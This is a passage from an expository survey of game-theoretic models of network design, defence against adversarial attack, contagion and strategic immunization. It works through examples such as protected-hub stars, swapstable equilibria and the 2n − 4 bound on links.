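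The gaps between groups that stop contagion also depend on the model's details. In his dissertation, Erol finds that firms that expect government bailouts worry less about their partners' partners and build more interconnected networks, with many firms linked to a few central ones. In the published version of the joint paper, Erol and Vohra (2022) report that stable networks have a core and a periphery even when all firms start out identical, whereas the 2014 version found isolated groups.

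## One designer draws the network and others attack or protect it

Measuring the harm from self-interest requires knowing the best possible network. One group of models finds it by letting a single designer, such as an army, a company or a government, draw all the links. In some of these models the designer also chooses whom to protect, so the only conflict is with the adversary. In others, each player decides whether to buy protection in a network she did not choose.

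### A protected hub or spare links

In *Network Design and Defence*, Dziubiński and Goyal (2012) let the designer move first. The designer builds links among n players at a cost of c_l each and protects any of the players at a cost of c_d each. The adversary sees the result and removes up to k players. Protection is perfect, and damage doesn't spread. In the basic version, the designer receives 1 if the survivors are still connected and 0 otherwise, minus the costs of links and protection.

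One way to survive the attack is to build spare links. Every player then needs at least k + 1 links, because the adversary could otherwise isolate her by removing all her neighbours. Each link joins two players, so the network needs at least n(k + 1)/2 links, rounded up. Frank Harary showed in 1962 that this number is enough.

The other way is protection. The network must be connected to begin with, which takes n − 1 links, and in a tree the designer has to protect everyone with more than one link. A star has only one such player, the hub. A star with a protected hub is therefore the cheapest protected network, however many players the adversary can remove. It costs less than the unprotected network if

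c_d < c_l × [⌈n(k + 1)/2⌉ − (n − 1)],

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With a hundred players, the choice depends heavily on the strength of the attack.

| Players the adversary can remove | Links without protection | Links in the star | Protect the hub if this costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99 | 1 link |
| 2 | 150 | 99 | 51 links |
| 5 | 300 | 99 | 201 links |

If even the cheaper design costs more than 1, the designer builds nothing. The result also depends on the adversary seeing the network before attacking. If two of the hundred players failed at random, an unprotected star would stay connected 98% of the time.

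The all-or-nothing payoff ignores how many players survive, so Dziubiński and Goyal also consider a version in which each surviving component of size x is worth f(x), where f grows at an increasing rate, as x² does. The designer then protects nobody, only the hub of a star, or everybody. Protecting the hub and a few outer players is no better than protecting the hub alone, because the adversary removes k others instead. Extra protection saves players only once at most k are left unprotected, and each further purchase then adds more value than the one before. With ten players, two removals and f(x) = x², the protected star is worth 8² = 64 after the attack and the fully protected network is worth 10² = 100. Protecting the other nine players is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 36/9 = 4 each.

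When the designer protects nobody, sacrificing some players can be the better choice. In one example, the adversary removes two of 28 players, and a network that stays connected after any two removals needs 42 links. The designer can instead build such a network among only 14 players, with 21 links, and attach one of the remaining 14 players to each of these inner players, for a total of 35 links. The adversary then removes two inner players and isolates their two partners, but for a narrow range of link costs, the seven links saved are worth more than the loss. Hoyer and De Jaegher (2016) found a similar sacrifice in *Strategic network disruption and defence*, where the designer can't protect anyone. When links are expensive, the designer leaves some players out and builds a smaller but stronger network among the rest.

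### Protection that can fail

Suppose an attack on a protected player succeeds with probability π. The adversary then disconnects a protected star with probability π. If two protected hubs are each linked to all the other players, he has to bring down both, and he succeeds with probability π².

Dziubiński and Goyal present this two-hub network as a possible optimal design for six players and two removals, but its costs rule that out. It has 8 links and 2 protected players. A cycle with 6 links and 6 protected players survives just as often, and an unprotected network with 9 links always survives. The two-hub network is cheaper than the cycle only if a link costs less than two protections, and better than the unprotected network only if a link costs more than two protections.

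Two hubs can be worthwhile against three removals, when the unprotected network needs 12 links. If links and protection cost 0.03 each and π is 0.2, the designer gets 0.66 from the two-hub network, 0.64 from the unprotected network and 0.62 from the protected star. So the intuition that unreliable protection calls for more hubs is sound, although Dziubiński and Goyal could not solve the general case.

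### Attacks on links

Protecting the hub of a star works because every route passes through it. When the adversary cuts links, the designer can't protect a star at a single point. In *Optimal design and defense of networks under link attacks*, Bravard, Charroin and Touati (2015) let the designer build ordinary links or more expensive protected ones, and require all n players to stay connected after k cuts.

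The best design is usually either a tree made entirely of protected links or an unprotected network in which each player has about k + 1 links. With six players and k = 2 cuts, the tree needs 5 protected links and the unprotected network needs 9 ordinary ones. The tree is cheaper if a protected link costs less than 9/5 = 1.8 times as much as an ordinary one.

A mixture of protected and ordinary links can be best when n is odd and k is even. Seven players with three links each would need 21 link ends, but each link has two ends, so the designer has to build 11 links, with one end to spare. Protecting a link in effect merges two players into one, leaving six units that need only 9 ordinary links. This design, with one protected link and 9 ordinary ones, is best when a protected link costs between 1.8 and 2 times as much as an ordinary one.

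### Repair after an attack

The designer can also accept the damage and repair it. In *A Dynamic Game Approach to Strategic Design of Secure and Resilient Infrastructure*, Chen, Touati and Zhu distinguish security, the ability to withstand an attack, from recovery afterwards. Their game runs from time 0 to time 1. The designer builds a network, the adversary cuts links, and after a delay the designer can add new ones. The designer's payoff is the fraction of time the network is connected, minus the cost of all links. The adversary's payoff is the fraction of time it is disconnected, minus the cost of the cuts.

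Suppose there are six players, each link costs 0.04, each cut costs 0.05, and the attack comes at time 0.3. If repair takes 0.1, the adversary gains at most 0.1 from disconnecting the network, so he makes at most two cuts. The designer can build 9 links, which withstand two cuts, for a payoff of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. If the designer instead builds a tree of 5 links, the adversary cuts one, the designer replaces it, and the payoff is slightly higher, at 1 − 0.1 − 0.24 = 0.66.

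If repair took 0.14, the tree would give only 0.62, and the spare links would be better. If it took 0.04, the adversary wouldn't attack, because even one cut would cost him more than he gained. The designer could then build a tree and keep 0.8. Fast repair can therefore replace spare links by making attacks unprofitable, although the example leaves out the cost of such fast repair.

### Why a star can also contain attacks that spread

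In the models above, an attack destroys only its target, but Goyal and Vigier (2014), in *Attack, defence, and contagion in networks*, let attacks spread. The designer draws the network and distributes a stock of defence among the players. The adversary then distributes his attack resources, and those that succeed can move along links to attack again. Each fight between attack and defence is a Tullock contest, in which a side's chance of winning depends on how much both sides commit. In the simplest form, *a* units of attack defeat *d* units of defence with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*).

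Goyal and Vigier show that in many different circumstances the best design is a star with all the defence at the hub. An attacker who has captured an outer player can reach the others only through the hub, where he meets the entire defence.

A simplified example shows how dividing the defence lowers the designer's expected value. Suppose the adversary has four units of attack and the designer has four units of defence. A surviving component is worth the square of its size, and we ignore any outer players captured along the way. If all four units defend a single hub, it survives with probability 1/2, so the designer expects half the network's full value. If the designer instead gives two units each to two linked hubs, each with half of the outer players, the adversary can send all four units against one hub, defeat it with probability 2/3, and then attack the other with the same odds. The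 designer keeps the whole network with probability 1/3, and half the players, worth a quarter of the full value, with probability 2/9. On average, the designer keeps about 39% of the full value.

Goyal and Vigier also identify conditions under which several hubs or separate components are better than a star. Contagion matters most when there is no defence. Dziubiński and Goyal point out that the designer then adds links if damage stays where it strikes, but splits the network into separate components if damage spreads.

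### When a star is too sparse

The star has few links, which is an advantage only if extra links have no value of their own. In *Secure and efficient networks* (Stupak 2023), each player's value equals her number of links, so players' values differ and every link adds 2 to the total. The adversary sees the network and attacks one player. The designer can protect a limited number of players, but doesn't know which one the adversary will attack. If the attack succeeds, the designer loses only the targeted player's value.

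The star is still the safest connected network, since its expected loss is never more than 1. But the complete network has so many more links that it is usually worth more to the designer. With five players, two of whom the designer can protect, the expected loss is 2.4 in the complete network and 0.7 in the star. At a link price of 1, the complete network's 10 links are worth 10 − 2.4 = 7.6 to the designer, and the star's 4 links are worth 4 − 0.7 = 3.3.

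The complete network is best at any link price below 1.70. The star is best only at prices above 1.78, when a link costs almost as much as it is worth. Between these two prices, the best networks have a well-connected core and a sparse periphery. With a very large number of players, the complete network is always best.

Stupak's result shows how much the case for the star depends on ignoring direct links. It is less informative about contagion, because attacks in this model cannot spread or disconnect the survivors, and those are the main dangers a protected hub guards against.

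### Which players are worth protecting

A designer often has to protect a network that already exists. In *How do you defend a network?*, Dziubiński and Goyal (2017) use two concepts from graph theory to describe the best attacks and defences. A separator is a set of players whose removal splits the network into more components. A transversal is a set that contains at least one player from every separator in a given collection, so protecting a transversal blocks all of those separators.

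The adversary pays for each player he attacks, so the designer can ignore separators that would cost the adversary more to attack than the damage is worth to him. Dziubiński and Goyal prove that the designer should protect either everyone or a minimal transversal, meaning one from which no player can be dropped. Its players are often not the most central by the usual measures.

In their star with four players, the best defence changes with the cost of attack. Each component is worth the square of its size, so the intact network is worth 16, and protecting each player costs 3.5.

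| Adversary's cost per attack | Designer protects | Adversary removes | Designer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Everyone | Nobody | 2 |
| 1 to 5 | Nobody | The hub | 3 |
| 5 to 7 | The hub | One outer player | 5.5 |
| 7 to 13 | The hub | Nobody | 12.5 |
| Above 13 | Nobody | Nobody | 16 |

When attacks cost very little, only full protection saves anything. When they cost slightly more, the designer does better to give up the hub, because the three isolated survivors are no longer worth attacking. Protecting the hub is worthwhile only when the adversary would not then remove most of the outer players. Adding links to a network can also lower the designer's payoff.

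Players who have to protect themselves face two problems. One protected member is enough to block a separator, so each member would prefer that another do it. But the network stays connected only if every separator is blocked, so a player may not protect herself unless she expects players in other separators to do so too. Dziubiński and Goyal show that together these problems can cause a very large loss of welfare.

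### Too little protection and too much

Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016), in *Network security and contagion*, study the players' incentives in more detail. The network is again given. Player i chooses a probability q_i of being immune, at a cost c(q_i) that rises ever more steeply. An infection starts at one player and reaches everyone connected to her through players who are not immune. Staying healthy is worth 1, and in the basic model links bring no benefit. Player i's expected payoff is

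1 − (1 − q_i) × P_i − c(q_i),

where P_i is the probability that the infection reaches her. She buys protection until a little more would cost as much as the risk it removes for her, and ignores the people she would otherwise infect.

If the infection starts at random, this leads to too little protection in any network where all players are in equivalent positions. For example, if two linked players each face a cost of q², each chooses q = 0.4 in equilibrium, but both would be better off if each chose 0.5.

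The error is largest for players who stand between others. In a star of four where nobody is protected, the infection reaches everyone. If the hub became immune, she would stay healthy and each outer player would fall ill only if the infection started with that player, so the hub's immunity would prevent 1 + 3 × 3/4 = 3.25 infections on average. An outer player's immunity would prevent 1 + 3 × 1/4 = 1.75. But each player considers only her own infection. When protection is expensive and everyone buys little, the hub and the outer players therefore buy almost the same amount, although the hub should buy nearly twice as much. In uneven networks, some players may also buy too much to make up for neighbours who buy too little.

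An attacker who chooses his target changes the incentives, because protection can then divert the attack to somebody else. With two unlinked players and the same cost of q², a random attack leads each to choose protection of 0.25, which is also best for the pair. If the attacker instead picks the less protected player, each wants to be slightly better protected than the other. In equilibrium they randomize, but neither ever chooses less than 0.5, and their payoffs add up to 0.5. With no protection, the attacker would infect one of them and the total would be 1.

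In a connected network, a player's protection shields its neighbours but also diverts attacks towards other players. Acemoglu and colleagues find that targeted attacks can therefore lead to too much or too little protection, even where random attacks always lead to too little. De Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019) studied players who share sensitive information with their contacts, and likewise found that players always invest too little in protection when attacks are random.

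### Drawing the network to guide the players

Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal, in *Individual Security, Contagion, and Network Design*, ask how far a designer can correct these mistakes by choosing the links. The designer draws a network, each player decides whether to buy perfect protection at a price c, and the adversary attacks one player to destroy as much value as possible. If that player is unprotected, the attack destroys her whole vulnerable region. A surviving component of size x is worth f(x), which its members share equally. With f(x) = x², each member gets x, the reachability benefit.

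A designer who also controlled protection would choose one of three designs, depending on its price. If protection is cheap, the designer protects everyone, and any connected network will do. At intermediate prices, the designer builds a star and protects only its hub. At high prices, the designer protects nobody and splits the network into equal components, with perhaps a smaller one left over. For 17 players, the next table compares this ideal with what the designer can guarantee, even in the worst equilibrium, when players choose their own protection.

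| Price of protection | Designer controls protection | Players choose protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 263.5: everyone protected | 263.5: everyone protected |
| 11 | 245: star with a protected hub | At least 133: a protected star of 12 and an unprotected group of 5 |
| 20 | 236: star with a protected hub | 65: unprotected groups of 8, 8 and 1 |

If protection costs 20, the hub of the star refuses to buy it. Her purchase would keep 16 players connected, herself included, and save 256 for the group, but she would receive only 16. Nobody would pay in any other network either, so the designer can only limit the damage by splitting the players up.

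At a price of 11, the hub is willing to pay for protection, but the outer players may pay as well. If everyone in the star is protected, a player who gives up her protection becomes the only possible victim, so nobody gives it up. The players then spend 187 and keep 102. To prevent this, the designer can separate five players from the rest and link them all to each other. None of them will pay 11 for a benefit of 5. The adversary destroys this group, worth 25, because removing one outer player from the star of 12 would reduce the star's value by only 23. The outer players in the star are then safe without protection. Cerdeiro and colleagues say this design works at prices between 10 and 16, but above 12 the hub would pay more than she receives.

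At low prices, the players may all go unprotected because nobody wants to buy protection first. In a complete network where nobody else is protected, a lone buyer would be the only survivor and receive 1, which is less than a price of 1.5. The designer can solve this with a windmill, a network in which one hub is linked to everybody and the others form separate, fully linked groups.

Suppose a network of six players consists of a hub, a group of three and a group of two. If only the hub is protected, the adversary destroys the group of three and the hub still receives 3, so she buys protection whatever the others do. A member of the threatened group then buys it because she would otherwise die. This leaves two unprotected pairs, each attacked with probability 1/2. A member of either pair expects 2 without protection and 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 with it, so she also buys it, and the process continues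 until everyone is protected. In a plain star, only the hub would buy protection, since each of the five outer players would accept a one-in-five chance of being attacked.

Choosing the network well limits the price of anarchy. This ratio is 236/65, about 3.6, with 17 players and a protection price of 20. With a thousand players at the same protection price, it is at most 1.02, because even if everyone in a star buys protection, they spend only 2% of what the network is worth. Cerdeiro and colleagues prove that the ratio approaches 1 whenever the benefit per player, f(n)/n, grows without limit. If this benefit levels off at a value p above the protection price c, the ratio is eventually at most about p/(p − c), which is 1.25 when p = 10 and c = 2. If p is no higher than c, the limit is about p/f(1).

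These bounds hold only for a designer who knows the price of protection and can choose every link. They also assume that the adversary chooses a single player to attack. An earlier version of the work, *Contagion Risk and Network Design* by Dziubinski, Cerdeiro and Goyal, also considers random attacks, as in an epidemic. Under random attacks, players no longer buy too much protection, because they can't divert the attack to someone else. To make them buy enough, the designer builds a dense network, which exposes everyone to infection and so gives each player a stronger reason to buy protection.

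## Attack and immunization chosen by the players themselves

In the model of Cerdeiro and colleagues, players choose their own protection, but a designer draws the network. Sanjeev Goyal, Shahin Jabbari, Michael Kearns, Sanjeev Khanna and Jamie Morgenstern introduced a model in 2016 with no designer, in which players choose both their links and their protection. A player who fears an attack can buy immunization, link to someone who has it, or form no links. Friedrich, Ihde and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Best Response Computation for Strategic Network Formation under Attack*, call the Goyal model the first to combine the two decisions.

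### The rules

All n players choose at the same time. Each can buy links to other players for C_E per link and immunize herself for C_I. The adversary then sees the finished network and attacks one unimmunized player, which destroys that player's whole vulnerable region.

Player i's expected payoff is

u_i = Σ [ Pr(T) × CC_i(T) ] − C_E × (links i bought) − C_I × y_i,

where the sum runs over all vulnerable regions T, and Pr(T) is the probability that the adversary attacks T. CC_i(T) is the size of player i's component after the attack on T, or 0 if she belonged to T. The last term, y_i, is 1 if she bought immunization and 0 otherwise. A player who dies has still paid for her links, so her payoff can be negative. If everyone is immunized, there is no attack.

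### Three adversaries

The players know the rule by which the adversary picks his target. Goyal and colleagues study three such rules:

- **Maximum carnage.** The adversary attacks the largest vulnerable region. If several regions tie, he picks one of them at random.
- **Random attack.** He picks a vulnerable player at random, so he is four times as likely to destroy a region of four as a region of one.
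- **Maximum disruption.** He attacks the region whose loss leaves the lowest social welfare, and again breaks ties at random.

In the following chain, players A and B are immunized and the other five are not:

1 – 2 – A – 3 – B – 4 – 5

The vulnerable regions are {1, 2}, {3} and {4, 5}. *Network Formation Games under adversary attack with immunization* (Jin, 2022) gives an example with the same regions and attack probabilities.

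| Region attacked | Players killed | Survivors' total benefit | Maximum carnage | Random attack | Maximum disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 2 | 25 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 0 |
| {3} | 1 | 18 | 0 | 1/5 | 1 |
| {4, 5} | 2 | 25 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 0 |

An attack on players 1 and 2 leaves five connected survivors, who receive 5 each. An attack on player 3 leaves six survivors in two separate groups of three, so they receive only 3 each. The maximum disruption adversary therefore attacks player 3, which kills fewer players but does more damage.

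Doubez and colleagues treat maximum carnage and maximum disruption as members of one family of adversaries. Each adversary attacks to minimize the sum of a function f(x) over the surviving components, where x is a component's size. The maximum carnage adversary uses f(x) = x and so minimizes the number of survivors, while the maximum disruption adversary uses f(x) = x² and so minimizes the survivors' total benefit.

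The disruption adversary can give players odd incentives. In an example by Doubez and colleagues, 25 players form three components. In the largest, which has 11 players, a pair and a group of eight are connected only through a vulnerable player k. The other two components are vulnerable regions of seven. The adversary attacks k because this leaves a total benefit of 2² + 8² + 7² + 7² = 166, while destroying a region of seven would leave 11² + 7² = 170.

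An immunized member of the pair is then left with a benefit of 2. Suppose she buys a link to someone in one of the regions of seven. An attack on k would now leave components of 9, 8 and 7, with a total benefit of 194, so the adversary instead destroys the region she linked to, including the player at the other end of her link. Player k survives, and the buyer's benefit rises to 11, so she would pay up to 9 for the link.

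### A star of ten players

The example in this section is an original calculation. Ten players face the maximum carnage adversary, with C_E = 2 and C_I = 3. One player, the hub, is immunized and buys no links. Each of the other nine, the spokes, buys a link to the hub but does not immunize.

The hub separates the spokes from one another, so each spoke is its own vulnerable region. The adversary kills one spoke at random, and the other nine players stay connected. The hub's payoff is 9 − 3 = 6. A spoke survives with probability 8/9 and then reaches nine players, so her expected payoff is (8/9) × 9 − 2 = 6. Social welfare is 60.

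The same star with no attack and no immunization has a welfare of 10 × 10 − 9 × 2 = 82. Attack and immunization therefore reduce welfare by 22. The hub's immunization cost accounts for 3 of this, and lost benefits account for the other 19, because nine players each reach nine, for a total benefit of 81 instead of 100.

The star is a Nash equilibrium. The hub has fewer options than a spoke. She is already linked to everyone, so her only real decision is whether to stay immunized. If she gave up immunization, all ten players would form one vulnerable region and die, and her payoff would be 0.

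| What one spoke does | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Keeps her link and stays vulnerable | 6 |
| Keeps her link and buys immunization | 9 − 2 − 3 = 4 |
| Moves her link to another spoke and buys immunization | 8 − 2 − 3 = 3 |
| Drops her link | 8/9 |
| Drops her link and buys immunization | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Moves her link to another spoke | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Adds a link to another spoke | 0 − 4 = −4 |

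In the last two rows, the two linked spokes form the only region with two players, so the adversary is certain to attack them. More links would lower these payoffs. An immunized player can reach at most nine survivors, and one link to the hub is enough to reach them all.

With ten players, this star is an equilibrium at any link price up to 7 and any immunization price from 1 to 9. Below 1, the spokes would immunize themselves too, since immunization removes a one-in-nine chance of losing a benefit of 9. Above 9, the hub would accept being destroyed rather than pay for immunization.

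Who buys the links also matters. In Bala and Goyal's game without attacks, the only star that passed the stricter equilibrium test was one whose hub paid for every link. Here the hub would pay at most 8/9 for a link to a spoke, because it connects her to only one player, who survives with probability 8/9, whereas the same link gives the spoke access to the whole network.

Jin proves that the star is also an equilibrium under random attack, for the same range of prices. However, a spoke who mistakenly moves her link to another spoke now dies with probability 2/9 rather than with certainty, and her payoff falls only from 6 to 5.

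### Cycles, petals and vulnerable hubs

Without attacks, every equilibrium network in Bala and Goyal's game is either empty or a tree. Adding attack and immunization allows many more equilibrium networks. The table gives six equilibria for ten players under maximum carnage. The equilibrium types come from Goyal and colleagues, and the payoffs are original calculations.

| Network | C_E | C_I | Links | Immunized players | Payoff if immunized | Payoff if vulnerable | Welfare |
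|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star with an immunized hub | 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Star with everyone immunized | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 | Hub 7, others 5 | – | 52 |
| Cycle, every second player immunized | 2 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 5.2 | 46 |
| Empty network | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.9 | 9 |
| Flower with three petals | 0.1 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 7.3 | 67.8 |
| Two vulnerable hubs | 0.1 | 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 3.7 | 39.4 |

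The first four networks are equilibria at the same prices, so prices alone don't determine which network forms. In the second star, everyone pays for protection and nobody can safely stop, which is the trap from the model of Cerdeiro and colleagues.

In the cycle, each player buys the link to the next, and every second player is immunized. An attack kills one vulnerable player and leaves the other nine in a connected chain. If a vulnerable player dropped her link, she would be at the end of a chain before the attack, and the death of any of the other four vulnerable players would cut her off from everyone beyond that player. Her payoff would fall from 5.2 to 4. If an immunized player dropped her link, her payoff would fall from 4 to 2.

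A flower consists of several cycles, called petals, that share one immunized player at the centre. Each petal in the table also has an immunized player at the tip and a vulnerable player on each side. The vulnerable players buy all the links. A vulnerable player's link to the tip is useful to her only if the attack hits the other vulnerable player in her petal, which happens with probability 1/6. She therefore keeps the link only if it costs no more than 1/6.

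Jin presents this flower as an equilibrium under random attack at a link price of 0.4, but that price is too high, because a vulnerable player who dropped the link to the tip would save 0.4 and lose only 1/6 on average. Longer petals make the links more valuable because more players depend on them. Flowers with longer petals can be equilibria even when a link costs more than 1.

The last network in the table is a complete bipartite network, in which each player is linked to everyone in the other group and no one in their own. One group has two vulnerable players, who each buy links to all eight immunized players in the other. This reverses the star, since the immunized players are at the edge and the hubs are the targets.

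The adversary kills one of the two hubs, each with equal probability. The surviving hub still connects everyone who is left, so a hub's link to each immunized player is worth 1/2 to her. Neither hub buys immunization because it costs 5 and would raise her expected benefit by only 4.5, half of 9. The eight other players keep their immunization because any one of them without it would form a single vulnerable region with both hubs and be certain to die.

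### Forests without immunization

If immunization is too expensive, players can also protect themselves by staying in small groups. Suppose 16 players form four separate stars of four, with nobody immunized, a link cost of C_E = 1 and an immunization cost of C_I = 9. The maximum carnage adversary destroys one star at random, so each player survives with probability 3/4. A hub expects a payoff of 4 × 3/4 = 3, and a spoke expects 3 − 1 = 2 because she pays for her link.

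A spoke who dropped her link would be safe but alone, with a payoff of 1. Anyone who linked to another star would create a region of eight, which the adversary would be certain to attack. A hub could buy immunization and link to the other three stars. The adversary would then destroy one of those three, and the hub would reach 12 players, but her payoff would be 12 − 3 − 9 = 0.

These groups stay small because players fear being in the largest region. Jin shows that the same forest is unstable under random attack. A spoke who leaves her star and buys a link to another one creates a region of five. The maximum carnage adversary would certainly attack it, but the random adversary hits it with probability 5/16. Her expected benefit rises from 3 to (11/16) × 5, or about 3.4, at the same cost. Jin proves that, for this reason, a forest of equal vulnerable trees, with or without some isolated players,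 is generally unstable under random attack. Two equal trees with no other players can be an exception, because a player who moves ends up in a region with more than half of all players.

Maximum disruption leads to different equilibria again, because it makes immunization more valuable to players whose loss would split the network. Take a tree of 15 players in which a root has two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren. The great-grandchildren are vulnerable, and the other seven players are immunized and pay for the links to their own children. Suppose C_E = 0.5 and C_I = 2.5.

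Against maximum carnage, a child of the root gains by giving up her immunization. All her neighbours are immunized, so she would be one of nine possible targets. She would lose 14/9 (about 1.6) on average and save 2.5. Against maximum disruption, she would be the only target if she gave up immunization, because her death would split the survivors into groups of 3, 3 and 8. She therefore keeps it, and the network is an equilibrium against maximum disruption.

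### Why there is always more than one target

In all the equilibria above with vulnerable players, the adversary has at least two regions to choose from. Goyal and colleagues prove that this holds for every such equilibrium under maximum carnage if there are at least two players.

If the attacker had only one target region, its members would be certain to die. If the region had several members, one of them must have paid for a link, and she would do better to pay for nothing. So the region would have to be a single player. Everyone else would then be immunized, since any other vulnerable player would be in a region at least as large.

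If some of the immunized players are linked, one of them paid for both a link and immunization and still has a positive payoff. The doomed player could copy her by buying immunization and a link to her, and would get a positive payoff instead of 0. If nobody is linked, an immunized player could give up her immunization and survive with probability 1/2, so she keeps it only if it costs at most 1/2, and at that cost the doomed player would buy it too.

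This result explains why links between vulnerable players are so dangerous in the examples. A player can rule out any new link that would create a region larger than every other.

### Swapstable equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to any other combination of links and immunization. With ten players, each has 1,024 combinations, and each additional player doubles that number. Goyal and colleagues therefore also use a weaker concept, swapstable equilibrium, in which no player can gain by dropping one link, buying one link, or swapping one link for another, by changing her immunization, or by combining one of these link changes with a change in immunization.

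Every Nash equilibrium is swapstable, but some swapstable equilibria are not Nash equilibria. Suppose 27 vulnerable players form nine stars of three, with C_E = 1, C_I = 4 and the maximum carnage adversary. The hub of a star has an expected payoff of 3 × 8/9, or about 2.7. If she buys immunization and a link to one other star, her payoff falls to about 0.6. If she buys immunization and links to all eight other stars, she is connected to 24 survivors, counting herself, and her payoff rises to 24 − 8 − 4 = 12. The network is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, but it is swapstable because swapstability only considers deviations that add at most one link.

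Swapstable equilibrium describes players who look for small improvements and can miss a large one. Goyal and colleagues simulated such players when no efficient method for finding a best response was known. Friedrich and colleagues soon found one for maximum carnage and random attack. *Computing a Best Response against a Maximum Disruption Attack* (Àlvarez and Messegué, 2023) gives a method for maximum disruption when the starting network is connected.

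### At most 2n − 4 links

With n ≥ 4 players, no Nash or swapstable equilibrium has more than 2n − 4 links, at any positive link price. For ten players, the limit is 16 links, compared with 45 in a complete network. The network with two vulnerable hubs reaches this limit.

The proof requires the adversary to be "well-behaved". Call two networks equivalent if, whichever player the adversary attacks, every player ends up in the same component in both. An adversary is well-behaved if each player's probability of being attacked is the same in any two equivalent networks. All three adversaries above are well-behaved.

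The condition ensures that a player who removes a redundant link saves C_E and changes nothing else. It fails, for example, for an adversary who always attacks the vulnerable player with the fewest links. A spoke might then buy an otherwise useless second link to make another spoke the target. Kliemann's uniform adversary creates a similar incentive to keep decoy links.

**Vulnerable regions are trees.** The members of a vulnerable region either all survive or all die. If the region contained a cycle, removing one link of the cycle would not separate any survivors. The adversary is well-behaved, so the attack probabilities would also stay the same. The buyer of that link would therefore drop it, and the network would not be an equilibrium.

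**Shrinking the regions.** We replace each vulnerable region with a single point and keep each immunized player as a separate point. Two regions never have a link between them, because linked regions would be one region. A region also never has two links to the same immunized player, because one would be redundant and its buyer would drop it.

**An equilibrium has no chords.** Suppose the shrunken network has a cycle with a chord between two of its points, y and z. An attack removes at most one point. If it removes y or z, the chord is useless afterwards. If it removes some other point, at least one of the two routes around the cycle still connects y and z. The network without the chord is therefore equivalent to the original. Because the adversary is well-behaved, dropping the chord doesn't change the attack either, so its buyer would drop it.

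**Counting the links.** Suppose first that the shrunken network has m points, with m at least 4. We repeatedly remove a point with at most two links until four points remain. Each removal takes away at most two links.

This process can't get stuck earlier. If it did, every remaining point would have at least three links. Wolfgang Mader proved in 1978 that if every point in a network has at least d links, then some two linked points have d routes between them that meet only at their ends. With d = 3, the link itself is one of these routes, and the other two form a cycle through both points. The link would then be a chord of that cycle, but no cycle in this network has a chord.

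So the process ends with four points, which can have at most four links without a chord. The shrunken network therefore has at most 2(m − 4) + 4 = 2m − 4 links.

**Restoring the regions.** A vulnerable region of s players is a tree with s − 1 links. Restoring it adds s − 1 players and s − 1 links. Altogether this adds n − m links, so the original network has at most

(2m − 4) + (n − m) = n + m − 4

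links. Since m is at most n, this is no more than 2n − 4. If m is 3 or less, the shrunken network has at most m links and the original at most n, which is also within the limit when n ≥ 4.

The expression n + m − 4 is more informative than the theorem because it depends on m, which is small when an equilibrium has large vulnerable regions. Such an equilibrium therefore has fewer links. The two-hub network reaches the maximum because each of its vulnerable regions is a single player.

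The proof assumes only that players notice when one of their own links is redundant. It does not depend on whether a player would gain by adding a link or changing her immunization, so it also holds for players who are much less sophisticated than those in a Nash equilibrium. But it does not show that equilibrium networks have high welfare, since the empty network also satisfies the limit. Goyal and colleagues needed a separate argument to show that equilibria with at least one link and one immunized player keep most of the possible welfare.

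### One attack and perfect immunization

The bound on links depends on the adversary making a single attack. If he could attack two vulnerable players in the ten-player cycle, he would split the survivors into two groups, and players might then pay for chords that could reconnect them. The star with an immunized hub depends much less on this assumption, because its survivors stay connected however many spoke players the adversary kills.

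The star is more sensitive to the assumption that immunization never fails. Suppose an attack on a spoke gets through to the hub with probability f and then kills everyone. The total benefit falls from 81 to 81(1 − f), so welfare is 60 − 81f. If immunization fails one time in ten, welfare drops by 8.1 to 51.9, and this loss is almost three times the 3 units that the hub spent on protection. As an extension, Goyal and colleagues suggest making the probability of failure depend on how much a player invests.

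Friedrich and colleagues consider it unrealistic that immunization costs the same for everyone. A player with many connections would probably have to spend much more on security than a player with few, so they propose a price that rises with the number of links. This would make protection most expensive for the star's hub, where it is needed. At a price of 1 per link, the hub would pay 9 and have nothing left, while a spoke would pay only 1. The players would then have less reason to rely on one highly connected, protected hub.

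### Certain spread and unwanted links

An attack in this model always spreads to every vulnerable neighbour. If nobody is immunized, everyone in the target's component dies, so players split into small groups when immunization is too expensive. *Network Formation under Random Attack and Probabilistic Spread* shows that connected networks can form without immunization if the attack crosses each link only with some probability.

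The model also simplifies by letting infection spread in both directions along a link. Friedrich and colleagues note that on the web, a user who downloads something gets the benefit and takes the risk of infection, while the provider risks little or nothing. They suggest a version with directed links to distinguish these two roles.

Players also can't refuse a link, even one that puts them in danger. In the ten-player star, a spoke who linked to another spoke would get both of them destroyed. Goyal and colleagues consider a version in which a player can block an incoming link at no cost, which removes both its benefit and its risk. Some equilibria of the original game then disappear, but nobody blocks a link in any equilibrium of the new game, and the results on the number of links, connectivity and welfare still hold.

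Blocking is a weak form of consent, because the buyer still pays the full price. The star remains stable when players can block links, since each spoke brings the hub an expected benefit of 8/9 for free. If both ends had to pay C_E = 2, the hub would lose money on every spoke and cut all nine links. Goyal and colleagues leave this version open, because most of their proofs consider a change by one player at a time, and a new link would require two players to act together.

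The effect of requiring consent may also depend on the adversary, as it does when the adversary cuts links. Kliemann (2013), in *The Price of Anarchy in Bilateral Network Formation in an Adversary Model*, proved that if links need consent and cost more than 1/2, the price of anarchy stays below a constant against an adversary who cuts a random link. This answered a question he had left open. Against his worst-case adversary, the price of anarchy can still grow as fast as the number of players.

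## How much welfare survives an attack

Without an attacker, players who build any links build a network with the highest possible welfare. In Bala and Goyal's game, every non-empty equilibrium is a tree that connects all n players. Each player reaches n players, counting herself, and together they pay for n − 1 links at a price of C_E each, so welfare is n² − C_E(n − 1). With a thousand players and a link price of 2, this is 998,002. Welfare here has the form n² − O(n), where O(n) stands for an amount that is at most a fixed multiple of n when n is large.

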